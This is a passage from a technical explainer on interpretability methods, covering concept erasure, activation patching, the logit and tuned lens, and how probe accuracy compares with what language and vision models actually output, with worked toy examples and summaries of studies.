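Here E[h] is the mean representation. The matrix W rescales the representation so that it varies equally in all directions, P projects onto the directions in which the rescaled representation covaries with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With k classes, LEACE removes at most k − 1 directions. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE therefore removes at most one direction in the rescaled space for a two-class concept.

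In a new version of the BERT experiment with 18 parts of speech, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common class. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, whereas LEACE had only mild effects until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues also identified layer 11 after subtracting the effect of random directions, so INLP's peak at layer 6 probably comes from removing information other than part of speech.

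Later layers can rebuild a concept erased from an earlier one, so *LEACE* also introduces concept scrubbing, which erases the concept from every layer in turn. It fits each layer's eraser to activations computed with the earlier layers already scrubbed. Scrubbing part of speech from Meta's LLaMA 7B raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, which would have made the model seem much more dependent on part of speech.

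Even LEACE may overstate how much some models depend on grammatical information. In Pythia 12B, an open language model, scrubbing that information raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20 bits per byte. This is worse than the 2.66 bits per byte of a predictor that ignores context and uses only token frequencies, so part of the increase must come from disrupted computation rather than from the missing information.

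A network can still use a concept after LEACE has removed all linear information about it. In XOR, the two inputs in class 1, (0,1) and (1,0), have the mean (0.5, 0.5), and so do the two in class 0. LEACE would leave these inputs unchanged because their class means are already equal, but one ReLU layer is enough to make the classes linearly separable. *LEACE* acknowledges that the method removes only linear information, and conjectures that blocking every nonlinear predictor without destroying other content is intractable in general.

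### Replacing an activation

Activation patching needs two inputs, a source and a target, for which the network gives different answers. The researcher runs the network on both and saves the activations, then runs it on the target again, replacing the activation at a chosen layer and position with the one from the source. The remaining layers run as usual. If the output moves towards the source's answer, the activation at that layer and position influences the output.

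The XOR network from the earlier sections is small enough to patch by hand. The source input is (1,1), with hidden vector (2, 1), and the target input is (0,1), with hidden vector (1, 0). Copying h_2 from the source changes the target's hidden vector to (1, 1), so the score h_1 − 2h_2 drops from 1 to −1, and the answer changes from 1 to 0, as in the source. Copying h_1 instead gives (2, 0) and a score of 2, so the answer stays at 1. But the answer still depends on h_1, because setting h_1 to zero for the input (0,1) changes it. Patching tests only the difference between the chosen inputs, so a unit that has no effect with one pair may have an effect with another.

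Removing a concept tests whether it is necessary for the network to get the right answer. Patching an activation from a source into a target tests whether changing that activation alone is sufficient to change the answer, while the rest of the network's state still comes from the target. Patching from an altered input into a normal one can also test necessity, since it shows whether the network still gives the same answer without the normal activation. These results all depend on what the rest of the network contains. An activation can be sufficient but not necessary if a second copy exists elsewhere, and necessary but not sufficient if the answer also depends on other activations.

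### A vision transformer that counts

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied patching and linear probes to the same network. They fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count between 1 and 10 black squares and rectangles, and it reached 100 percent accuracy on test images. The network has patch tokens and a class token, the latter of which collects information for the final prediction.

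Their basic pair is an image with two objects, A and B, and the same image without B. They ran the network on both images and copied one token's activation from one run into the other, one layer at a time and in both directions.

| Token copied | Layers at which the answer followed the source | Probe accuracy for the count at those layers |
|---|---|---|
| The patch that contains B in one image and is empty in the other | Early | Low |
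| Object A, which is in both images | Middle | Rising, but still weak |
| The class token | Last | Over 90% |

In the middle layers, a probe could already read the count from the class token with over 90 percent accuracy, but copying that token did not change the answer. In the last layers, probe accuracy on the object tokens also exceeded 90 percent, but copying them no longer had any effect. Object A looks the same in both images, so its middle-layer token must have contained information about the rest of the image, even though a probe could read the count from it only poorly.

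But the object tokens did not carry a complete count. Huang and Chang copied the rectangle's token from an image with three objects into a version with only the rectangle. The answer rose from 1 to 2 at layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0), but it never reached 3. They tested 20 pairs of images with different counts and saw the same general pattern.

They tentatively suggest that attention in the middle layers is still moving information from the object tokens to the class token. This would explain why copying the class token there had no effect, since later layers kept adding information from the target image's objects. The null result therefore doesn't show that the network ignores the class token's earlier content. A better test would copy the class token and also block its attention to the other tokens in all later layers. If the answer then matched the source image's count, this would show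 that the network can use the count in the middle layers.

Overfitting may explain some of the probes' low accuracy on object tokens. The probes trained on 750 of the dataset's 1,000 images, and each token has 768 features, so a linear probe could fit any labels on the training set. But the same amount of data was enough for over 90 percent accuracy in the last layers, so the count was probably harder to extract from earlier layers.

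### A transformer that extracts digits

In natural images and text, it is usually unclear which intermediate quantities a network should compute. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, chose a task with an explicit formula. Given a number N, a base B and a digit position D, the network must output the digit at position D when N is written in base B:

answer = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

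For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, 255/16 ≈ 15.9, which rounds down to 15. Dividing 15 by 16 leaves a remainder of 15. Three 10-layer transformers, trained from different random starting weights, averaged 99.83 percent accuracy on combinations of N and B not in the training data.

The formula suggests that the network computes B^D, then the quotient, then the answer. D comes last in the prompt, so its position has access to all three inputs and could compute the quotient for the output positions. Darade and Thorat trained linear probes to predict each quantity and measured R², the share of the quantity's variance that the probe explains.

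| Quantity | Position and layer with the best probe | R² | R² using only N, B and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | D, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N/B^D, exact or rounded down | D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| The answer | Second output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The probe results fit the formula very well, but probes could also decode the quotients to a substantial degree from untrained networks with the same architecture, in some cases almost as well as after training. For the quotients at D's position, training closed at most 33 percent of the gap between the untrained network's R² and a perfect score, compared with 98 percent for B^D at layer 0. A high R² for the quotient is therefore weak evidence that the network had learned to compute it.

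Darade and Thorat then blocked attention from the output positions to D's position. Blocking it in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75 percent, and blocking it in layers 2 to 9 lowered accuracy to 91 percent. Adding layer 1 lowered it to 35 percent. Attention in layer 1 reads D's state as it was after layer 0, before the quotient is most decodable. The outputs therefore probably don't rely mainly on the later states, where the quotient is easier to decode. The experiment doesn't identify what they read, however, because the quotient was already highly decodable early on.

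Darade and Thorat answered that question more directly by patching. In attention, each position has a key vector, which influences how much attention it gets, and a value vector, which is the content it passes on. They replaced only the keys and values that the output positions received from D's position, at every layer, with those from a donor prompt. If the outputs were using a quotient from that position, a donor with a different N or B should change the answer.

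With donors that differed only in N or only in B, the networks gave the original answer 100 percent of the time. With donors that differed only in D, they gave the donor's answer 99.84 percent of the time and never gave the original answer. The outputs therefore use information about D from D's position, not the quotient, although the quotient is also highly decodable there.

The network could still have combined N, B and D somewhere else before the output. To check, Darade and Thorat worked backwards from the output positions, cutting attention connections and keeping those whose removal reduced accuracy. The resulting circuit kept 28 percent of the possible connections between positions and reached 93.4 percent accuracy. N, B and D travelled to the outputs by mostly separate routes, and 17 of the 18 connections in the combined circuits appeared in all three networks. This search finds one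 sufficient circuit, but there may be others.

Darade and Thorat did not work out how the output positions combine the three inputs, so the network may still compute a quotient there. They claim only that the outputs do not receive the quotient at D's position. They suggest that this quotient may be a by-product. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so operations that the outputs need may also produce related quantities at positions where nothing uses them.

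### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

Probes and interventions agree in the Othello experiments. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes Othello-GPT as a 25-million-parameter transformer that makes legal moves over 99 percent of the time, although its training included no explicit rules. The probes described earlier could recover which player owned each piece.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) tests whether the network uses this board. The researchers changed the activations until the board predicted by a probe differed in exactly one square, then let the network finish its computation. Changing one square changes which moves are legal, so a network that uses the board should predict different moves. The network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board rather than on the real one.

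The original study used nonlinear probes. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that Nanda and colleagues later made similar edits with simple vector arithmetic. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), linear edits, like linear decoding, worked when the labels were "mine" and "yours" but not when they were black and white, so the probe and the intervention point to the same variable.

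This is much stronger evidence of use than a drop in accuracy would be. Editing an unused copy of the board should have had no effect, and random damage would hardly ever produce the set of moves legal on a particular altered board. But the edits don't identify the layer that computed the board, because a layer may have received it from an earlier one through the residual stream.

### When removal leaves the concept in place

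The simplest way to remove a concept is to remove the direction that a probe found, but this often fails. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained transformers, recurrent networks and versions of Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, on tasks that require keeping track of something, such as whether a string of bits so far contains an odd number of ones (parity) or how deeply a series of brackets is nested. Jiang then removed the direction that a probe had found and trained a new probe on the altered activations.

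The new probe was usually as accurate as the old one. For parity in one layer of Mamba, accuracy was 0.987 before removal and 0.988 after. Removing one direction changed probe accuracy by more than 0.02 in only two of 60 trained networks.

Jiang explains this with a representation that contains a binary label y twice, h = (y, y). A probe may use only the first number, so that w = (1, 0) and removal gives h' = (0, y). The old probe then fails, but a new one can use the second number. If the rest of the network reads the first number, its output breaks, and if it reads the second, its output stays the same. Neither result shows what the network would do without y, because h' still contains it.

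The theorem behind LEACE explains the general case. If δ is the difference between two class means, removing the direction w leaves a difference of δ − (δ·w)w. This is zero only if w is parallel to δ. A trained probe's weights usually aren't, because they also depend on noise and correlations among the features, so another probe can still find the concept after the removal. In Jiang's example, δ points along (1, 1), and removing that direction gives (0, 0), which erases both copies. Removing one direction can therefore be enough to erase a two-class concept linearly, provided the direction comes from the class means rather than the probe's weights.

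Jiang instead used INLP to remove up to 100 directions from networks with 128 features per layer. On parity and on a task about permutations, removing a single direction had reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9 percent. Removing the larger set reduced it by 78 to 98 percent in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Removing random sets of the same size reduced it by less than 4 percent. These networks therefore needed information that had seemed unused when only one direction was removed.

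A large effect from removing one direction can also be misleading, because the network may still have the information. On the bracket task, the transformer lost close to a third of its accuracy when that direction was removed, but a new probe could still extract the nesting depth perfectly.

In one of the four Mamba networks trained on parity, INLP had to remove only 23 directions to lower the probe's score to 0.514 (chance is 0.5), yet the network still solved the task as well as before. The network may have encoded parity nonlinearly at that layer, or solved the task without using parity information from there.

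Tests of sufficiency and necessity also gave different results in a pretrained Mamba with 130 million parameters. On parity, patching one of its last layers recovered 97.5 percent of the logit difference between the two inputs, while removing the probe's direction at any layer had no clear effect. In the last layer, that direction carried no more variance than a random one, so removing it changed very little. Removing 256 directions eliminated 89 percent of the network's above-chance accuracy.

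In these larger models, though, INLP reduced the probe's accuracy to chance in only 4 of 16 cases. Jiang therefore treats the measured losses as lower bounds on the effect of complete erasure. That is reasonable if the losses come mainly from removing the concept, but removing more directions also destroys more unrelated information. On the bracket task, removing 256 random directions caused a 42 percent loss in Pythia, a transformer of similar size.

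### Unnatural states and backup routes

An intervention can also fail by putting the network into a state that no input produces. The XOR network's only hidden vectors are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). Patching h_2 alone created (1, 1), which produced a score of −1 that the network never gives normally. A larger network's response to such a state may provide little evidence of how it usually works.

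Random directions are the standard control for this problem. Jiang also used random directions along which the activations varied about as much as along the probe's direction. Removing them reduced performance by at most 0.4 percent in all 32 comparisons, so the amount of variance removed does not explain the larger drops. But later layers may barely use a random direction. The control therefore cannot show whether a network fails because it lacks the concept or because it gets an unusual value in a direction it is sensitive to.

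Darade and Thorat turned to patching partly for this reason. Patching replaces activations with ones the network produced on a real input, though the combination of source and target activations may still be new. Testing for a specific answer also helps rule out the possibility that patching merely disrupted the network. A disrupted network could easily give a wrong answer, but it is very unlikely to give exactly the donor's answer 99.84 percent of the time.

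Backup routes cause the opposite error, where a concept the network uses seems unused because removing it from one place has no effect. If two positions both carry the class and either one is enough, removing the class from one position at a time would make both seem unused. In the layer resets described in the previous section, single layers similarly seemed dispensable, but groups of them did not.

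Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, report a possible backup route in BAGEL, a model that both interprets and generates images. On text-only reasoning tasks, removing one direction associated with image generation harmed spatial reasoning more than symbolic reasoning. Removing the corresponding direction for image understanding did not have this selective effect, even though a probe using only that direction reached an accuracy of 0.73.

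After removing the generation direction, they amplified 16 directions from the understanding pathway, and accuracy on the spatial tasks rose by 6.9 points. They interpret this pathway as a distributed backup. But accuracy on the symbolic tasks rose by almost as much, 5.1 points, so the evidence for a specifically spatial backup is weak. Removing the information from both pathways together would better test whether one compensates for the other.

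### Patches that act through a dormant route

Researchers often patch only some directions of an activation to try to isolate one concept. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can change the output as if it had changed the concept, even when the network does not normally use those directions.

A representation made up of three numbers is enough to reproduce the problem. Suppose a concept f is either 1 or −1, and the representation is h = (f, 0, f). The output is h_3 + 2h_2, so it depends on the third number but not the first. The second number is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is 0 for every input.

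Patching along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, from a source with f = 1 into a target with f = −1, replaces the target's component along v, −1/√2, with the source's, 1/√2. This adds (1, 1, 0) to the target, which changes it from (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1). The output changes from −1 to 1, the source's answer. The patch worked by activating h_2, which plays no part in normal runs, so the result could mislead a researcher into concluding that the network reads the concept along v.

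Copying h_1 and h_2 separately would reveal the mistake here, because neither change alone affects the output. Makelov and colleagues argue that a successful patch needs additional evidence of this kind, though they do not reject subspace patching in general.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it, so a test based on it may reject a good explanation. They also attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues observed in practice to how those experiments trained and evaluated the patches. They still credit the examples with advancing the field.

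The toy example shows that an illusion is possible, not that it is common. The risk is greatest when a researcher searches for whichever directions make a patch succeed, because a patch counts as successful whether it works through a dormant route or a normal one. Copying a whole activation avoids this particular problem. In the example, it would also copy h_2 = 0, so the dormant route would stay dormant. Huang and Chang copied whole tokens, and Darade and Thorat copied all of the keys and values from one position. The edits to Othello-GPT carry somewhat more risk because they changed only part of an activation, but the researchers chose them to alter a probe's reading of the board, not to produce particular moves.

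## Language models whose layers hold an answer that their output does not give

A language model can answer a question incorrectly while a probe on one of its layers answers it correctly. The model may have computed the answer but not output it, or the probe may have computed the answer from information that the model never combined. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers also apply the model's own output head to an earlier layer and check what answer it gives.

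### Applying the head to earlier layers

A language model's head, the unembedding matrix W_U, has one weight vector per token, about 50,000 in GPT-2 and over 250,000 in BLOOM, a multilingual model. The model normalises the final residual stream and multiplies it by W_U to get the logits. The final stream is the stream at any layer ℓ plus everything that the remaining layers add:

logits = LayerNorm(h_ℓ + Σ_{k≥ℓ} F_k(h_k)) W_U

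Here F_k(h_k) is what layer k adds. The logit lens drops the sum:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm(h_ℓ) W_U

The logit lens gives the prediction that the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. After the last layer, this is the model's actual output. The lens has no trained weights, so it can't learn a task by itself, which makes its successes easier to interpret than a probe's.

The logit lens's failures are harder to interpret than its successes. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, report that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but gives no sensible predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction is often the input token in more than half the layers.

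They also found that the lens is biased towards some tokens. They averaged the probability that the lens gave each token over many texts and compared the result with the same average for the model's final output. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The final outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

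### Layers that use different coordinates

Training doesn't require a middle layer to store an answer in the directions that the head reads. Suppose the stream consists of two numbers, the head's weights are (1, 0) for "yes" and (−1, 0) for "no", and a middle layer holds (0, 1) when the answer is yes and (0, −1) when it is no. Leaving normalisation aside, the logit lens gives both words a logit of 0, while a linear probe that reads the second number is always right. If the next layer adds the second number to the first, the stream becomes (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and the head also gets every answer right.

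The tuned lens corrects for such differences with a trained matrix A_ℓ and vector b_ℓ for each layer:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

In the example, A_ℓ could copy the second number into the first. The vector b_ℓ accounts for the average of what the remaining layers add, which the logit lens treats as zero. Belrose and colleagues train A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final output. Across the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had a lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer. A lens trained on one layer also worked fairly well on nearby layers, which suggests that the coordinates change gradually from layer to layer.

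A tuned lens is trained to match the model's output, not the correct answer, so if the model gets a question wrong, a good tuned lens should make the same mistake. This makes it better suited to tracing how the model's prediction forms than to finding an answer that the model doesn't give. Finding such an answer requires a probe trained on correct answers.

### Three readings of the same sentences

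*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) compares a model's answer, the logit lens and a linear probe on 48 sentences, 16 each in English, Chinese and German. Half the sentences in each language use object control, as in "John told Mary to leave", where Mary is the one who leaves. The other half use subject control, as in "John promised Mary to leave", where John is the one who leaves. Choosing the noun nearest to "leave" gives the right answer only for object control.

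Each reading chooses between the two nouns, so chance is 0.5:

- For the model's answer, Lu and colleagues compared the probabilities of two continuations, once after a question and once after a request to pick the better paraphrase, and averaged the two accuracies.
- For the head, they applied the logit lens to every layer without either prompt and reported the best layer.
- For the probe, they trained linear classifiers at every layer on five combinations of the activations at the nouns and the verb. They tested each on sentences left out of its training and reported the best.

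| Model | Model's answer | Head at its best layer | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B Base | 0.594 | 0.708 | 0.938 |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 0.510 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 0.792 | 0.792 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Base | 0.573 | 0.688 | 0.812 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.510 | 0.583 | 0.625 |
| Gemma-4 E4B Base | 0.562 | 0.604 | 0.604 |
| Gemma-4 E4B Instruct | 0.469 | 0.583 | 0.667 |

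In all seven models, the probe scores at least as high as the head, and the head scores at least as high as the answer. This order is less reliable within single languages. Lu and colleagues count three exceptions among the 21 combinations of model and language, but their figures contain eight, none larger than one and a half sentences out of 16.

The choice of scores also favours this order. The answer's score is an average over two prompts, while the other two scores are each the best of many attempts. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, so its probe score is the best of 200. If 200 classifiers each guessed 48 times by flipping a coin, the best would be right about 70 percent of the time. Neighbouring layers are similar, so picking the best probably inflates the real score by less than this. Luck could still explain much of the difference between columns in the last three rows, but it cannot explain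 the Qwen probes' scores of 0.938 and 1.000.

The largest gap is for Qwen3-0.6B Instruct on the 24 subject-control sentences. With the question prompt, the model's accuracy is 0.250, compared with 0.667 for the head and 0.903 for the probe. The head's accuracy is also 0.667 on all 48 sentences, so that figure may not be specific to the subject-control ones. The much larger Qwen3-14B Instruct chooses the right paraphrase for 0.958 of the object-control sentences but only 0.583 of the subject-control ones, although its best probe classifies all of those correctly. Lu and colleagues conclude that the final decoding step does not use information that the model has encoded, a pattern consistent with a preference for shortcuts such as the nearest noun.

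### What could cause the gap

When a probe finds the right answer in a model's layers but the model's output does not give it, the cause could be the prompt, the probe, later layers that outweigh the right answer, or an output head that decodes the last layer poorly.

The prompt explains most of the larger model's result. Lu and colleagues also ran prompts that offered the two options in both orders and averaged the results. With these prompts, Qwen3-14B Instruct got 0.938 or 0.958 of the subject-control sentences right, depending on the format. In another format it scored 0.500. The information evidently reached the output under some prompts, so the score of 0.583 reflects the particular prompt more than what the model can decode.

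Other models' accuracy also depended on the prompt. Llama-3.2-1B Instruct scored 0.719 with a prompt that did not explicitly state the task, higher than both its 0.510 in the table and the 0.625 of its best probe there. But balancing the options did not fix the low accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, which scored 0.500 and 0.562 over all 48 sentences, so its low score needs another explanation.

The probe's score of 0.903 in the hardest case is weak evidence that the small model had encoded who leaves. The main verb determines the answer in these sentences, so a probe can succeed by memorising which verbs behave like "promise". All eight German subject-control sentences use the same verb. Lu and colleagues checked for memorisation by holding out every sentence with a given main verb and training the probe on the rest. For Qwen3-14B Instruct, the accuracy of a probe on the second noun and the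 verb fell only from 0.958 to 0.944 on subject-control sentences. For all six smaller models, the best probe's accuracy on these sentences fell by at least 30 points.

Even the larger model's probe, which scored 1.000 on subject control, had an easier task than the model. It used only the activation at a verb's position and only had to sort sentences into two types, while the model must also connect the type with the right name. The model's layers clearly represent the difference between "told" and "promised" in a way that extends to new verbs, but the probe does not show that they represent John as the person who leaves.

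Probe accuracy stayed high to the end of the network, so later layers did not erase the information, but they could still add something that outweighs it, such as a preference for the nearest noun. A model that always chose the nearest noun would get every object-control sentence right and every subject-control sentence wrong. With the question prompt, Qwen3-0.6B Instruct scored 0.583 on object-control sentences and 0.250 on subject-control sentences, while the base version scored 0.375 and 0.708. The nearest-noun shortcut can therefore explain only some of the errors.

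Lu and colleagues also patched activations from one sentence into another of the same language and type, one layer at a time. They measured how much more often this corrected a wrong answer when the model had got the source sentence right than when it had got it wrong. In two base models, this difference on subject-control questions peaked within two layers of the best probe. In two instruction-tuned models it peaked ten layers later, at 0.37 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.19 for Qwen3-14B. They infer that instruction tuning makes the answer appear later in the network in the form that the head can use.

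This would explain why a probe succeeds at layers where the model's own head does not. However, the result comes from a few dozen sentences, and patching at the layer that helped Qwen3-14B most on subject control made its object-control answers worse by 0.42. If that layer held the answer in usable form, patching should have helped with both.

The image classifiers that improved with a new head showed that a head can misread the last layer. The three readings can't establish that this happened here, because the probe takes activations from the nouns and the verb, while the head produces the answer from the end of the prompt. The head can't use information that is still at "promised" in the final layer. A probe on the final layer at the position where the answer begins would test whether a different linear head could have given the right answer.

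Lu and colleagues tested whether the probe's direction affects the output by adding it to the activations of Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, at the positions that the probe had used and at strengths from −5 to 5. None of the 32 answers that they tracked flipped. The model may still use the same information along other directions, since a trained probe's weights often don't match the direction that the network uses.

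### Steering towards answers that the lens cannot read

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compares what a lens can read in a model with what the model does after an intervention. To get a function vector for a task, such as naming capitals, Nadaf subtracted the average activation on prompts without examples from the average on prompts with worked examples. Adding this vector to the residual stream often makes the model perform the task without examples. The experiments covered all 72 combinations of 12 tasks and 6 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

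For each combination, Nadaf looked for the correct answer in activations from prompts with no steering and no examples. Nadaf counted a method as finding the answer if, at the method's best layer, the correct token was among its ten highest-scoring tokens at least 10 percent of the time. The nonlinear probe also had to outperform the same probe trained on shuffled labels.

| Method | Combinations it was the first to read |
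|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61 |
| Tuned lens | 1 |
| Nonlinear probe with 1,024 hidden units | 5 |
| None of them | 5 |

Another count in the same paper gives the logit lens 56 combinations rather than 61.

In the most striking case, naming capitals with Llama-3.1-8B, steering reached 88 percent accuracy with the best prompt template, while the lens had the right token in its top ten at most 5.6 percent of the time. But the lens result comes from runs without steering or examples, in which the model named the right capital only 8 percent of the time, so there was hardly any correct answer to find. The function vector probably supplied a missing instruction. Nadaf reaches a similar view, because applying the head to function vectors gives mostly incoherent tokens, even for vectors that steer with over 90 percent accuracy.

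The tuned lens in this study is also much weaker than the one that Belrose and colleagues proposed. It can scale and shift each number in the stream but can't move information from one number to another, so it would fail on the two-number example above. A full lens can correct everything that this restricted one can, and more, so its failure would be stronger evidence, although Nadaf argues the opposite.

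The combinations that only the nonlinear probe could read are better evidence of information that the head doesn't read. When Gemma-2-9B Instruct had to name a word's first letter, the lens had the right token in its top ten 8.1 percent of the time and the probe 91.2 percent, compared with 34.6 percent for the copy of the probe trained on shuffled labels. Nadaf trained no linear probe, so this information may be linearly available, but in directions that the head doesn't read.

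The answer may still be present in the five unread combinations. Three of them involve naming an object's colour, a task with only about eight possible answers. A probe can fit all of these into its top ten without using any information about the object. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 88 and 99 percent, which left the real probes little room to do better. The nonlinear probe also missed answers that the lens found. For capitals in Gemma-2-9B Base, the probe scored 0 percent, probably because many of the answers in its test set were missing from its training set, while the lens scored 93 percent.

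### Answers to factual questions

A probe can also predict whether an answer the model just wrote is correct. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested this on four models and ten datasets in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. The models wrote free-form answers, and linear probes predicted from a single token's activation whether each answer was correct. The probes worked best on the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

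The table compares them with two measures that use the model's output. The first is the probability the model assigned to its own words, using whichever version of this measure did best. The second is the model's reply when asked whether its answer is true. The values are AUROC, so chance is 0.5.

| Model and dataset | Probability of the words | Asking the model | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
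|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, Winobias | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, Math | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, Winobias | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, Math | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

The probe on the answer tokens scores highest in every row, though for Llama on TriviaQA it leads by only 0.04. Much of its success may come from detecting hard questions, because a probe at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, also does well. The further gain from probing the answer tokens is better evidence that the layers contain information about whether the answer is correct.

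Orgad and colleagues found that their probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. On other tasks the probes did no better than measures based on the model's probabilities, so their success does not show that the model has a general representation of truth that the head does not use. Detecting a mistake is also easier than supplying the right answer, since the probe only has to classify words that are already in the text.

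Orgad and colleagues report that a model's activations can favour the correct answer to a question while the model consistently writes a wrong one. *Inside-Out* (2025) measures internal and expressed knowledge on a common scale and finds that the models it tests encode more knowledge than they express, to varying degrees. In extreme cases, a model gets a perfect score on the internal measure for a question but is very unlikely to produce the right answer even once in repeated sampling. Repeated sampling rules out one unlucky choice of words as the cause, but a poor prompt could still make the right answer unlikely in every sample.

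### Questions about images

Vision-language models have an image encoder, which turns a picture into vectors, and a language model, which answers questions using those vectors. They can perform poorly at recognising basic shapes and at simple visual arithmetic. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) cites research suggesting that the language model may cause these errors even when the encoder's representations are adequate. In that case, a probe on the encoder could answer questions that the complete model gets wrong.

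The language model may rely on what is usually true rather than on the image. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tested models on classic visual illusions and on altered versions with different correct answers. Many models gave the same answer to both. High accuracy on the original illusions may therefore reflect memorised answers, and in later layers these could outweigh the evidence from the image encoder.

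But the same behaviour would result if the encoder's output did not capture the alteration, and *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* lists low image resolution and entangled visual representations among the possible causes. To test this, researchers could train a probe on the encoder's output to tell the original pictures from the altered ones. If the probe succeeded on new pictures while the model's answer stayed the same, the failure would lie after the encoder. Researchers could then train the language model on the same labelled pictures to find out whether it can't use the difference or merely wasn't prompted to.

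## Does linear availability before the head show that the head is not the source of the decision?

When a probe on an intermediate layer classifies as well as the whole network, it is tempting to conclude that the network has already decided by that layer. The argument has four steps:

1. A linear probe on layer k is as accurate as the network.
2. So some linear map from layer k is enough to classify the inputs.
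3. Whatever is enough at layer k is what the network uses.
4. So the network makes its decision by layer k, and the head only reports it.

Steps 1 and 2 concern a classifier outside the network. Step 3 concerns the network itself, and it does not follow from them.

### Equal accuracy can hide different decisions

Step 1 is an empirical claim, and it is false for some networks. In Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50, the best probe before the last block had an error of 0.39, while a ResNet-50 with its own head typically has an error of about 0.25. Step 1 is close to true for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, where a probe on layer 7 reaches 98 percent of the network's final accuracy.

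Even then, the probe and the network may classify some images differently, as two equally accurate probes can. If each misclassifies 100 of 1,000 images and they share no errors, they disagree on 200.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure how far two classifiers' errors coincide. They take the share of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong, c_obs, and compare it with the share one would expect if the errors were independent:

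c_exp = p_1 p_2 + (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here p_1 and p_2 are the two accuracies. With 90 percent each, c_exp is 0.82.

| Errors in common | Images that only one gets right | c_obs | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 180 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 200 | 0.80 | −0.11 |

With more than two classes, κ can be 1 even if the classifiers give different wrong answers, so a researcher should also compare the answers themselves.

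A high κ is still weak evidence about a particular layer. Geirhos and colleagues tested sixteen standard image classifiers on altered pictures, such as silhouettes, and found that pairs of networks shared errors more consistently than pairs of people did. The networks were separate and had different architectures, so their agreement must come from things like image difficulty and similar training. A layer 7 probe's agreement with its own network is therefore evidence about layer 7 only if it exceeds the agreement of a separately trained network. Even identical answers do not imply an identical method. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting algorithms that always return the same list by different steps.

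### What is enough to classify and what the network uses

Step 2 follows from step 1 if the probe's accuracy holds on new inputs. Lee and colleagues define a feature as linearly represented at a layer if there are weights W and a bias b whose expected loss on a given dataset is at most some tolerance ε. This definition requires only that such a map exists, regardless of what later layers do. Under their separate definition of use, intervening on the layer must change the output in the corresponding way. Step 3 wrongly assumes that a feature that meets the first definition also meets the second.

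#### An unused copy

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) give a counterexample in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. Their network adds three numbers i, j and k. Its hidden layer holds (i + j, i + j + k, k), and its output weights are (0, 1, 0). For the input (1, 2, 3), the hidden layer is (3, 6, 3) and the output is 6. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first unit, but that unit has an output weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the output.

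Changing the output weights to (1, 0, 1) leaves the output at i + j + k for every input, but the network now computes it by adding k to i + j. If we replace the first unit's value with 9, its value for the input (4, 5, 6), the original network still outputs 6, while the altered one outputs 9 + 3 = 12. The two versions have the same hidden layer, probe results and normal outputs, so only an intervention can show which one uses the first unit's sum.

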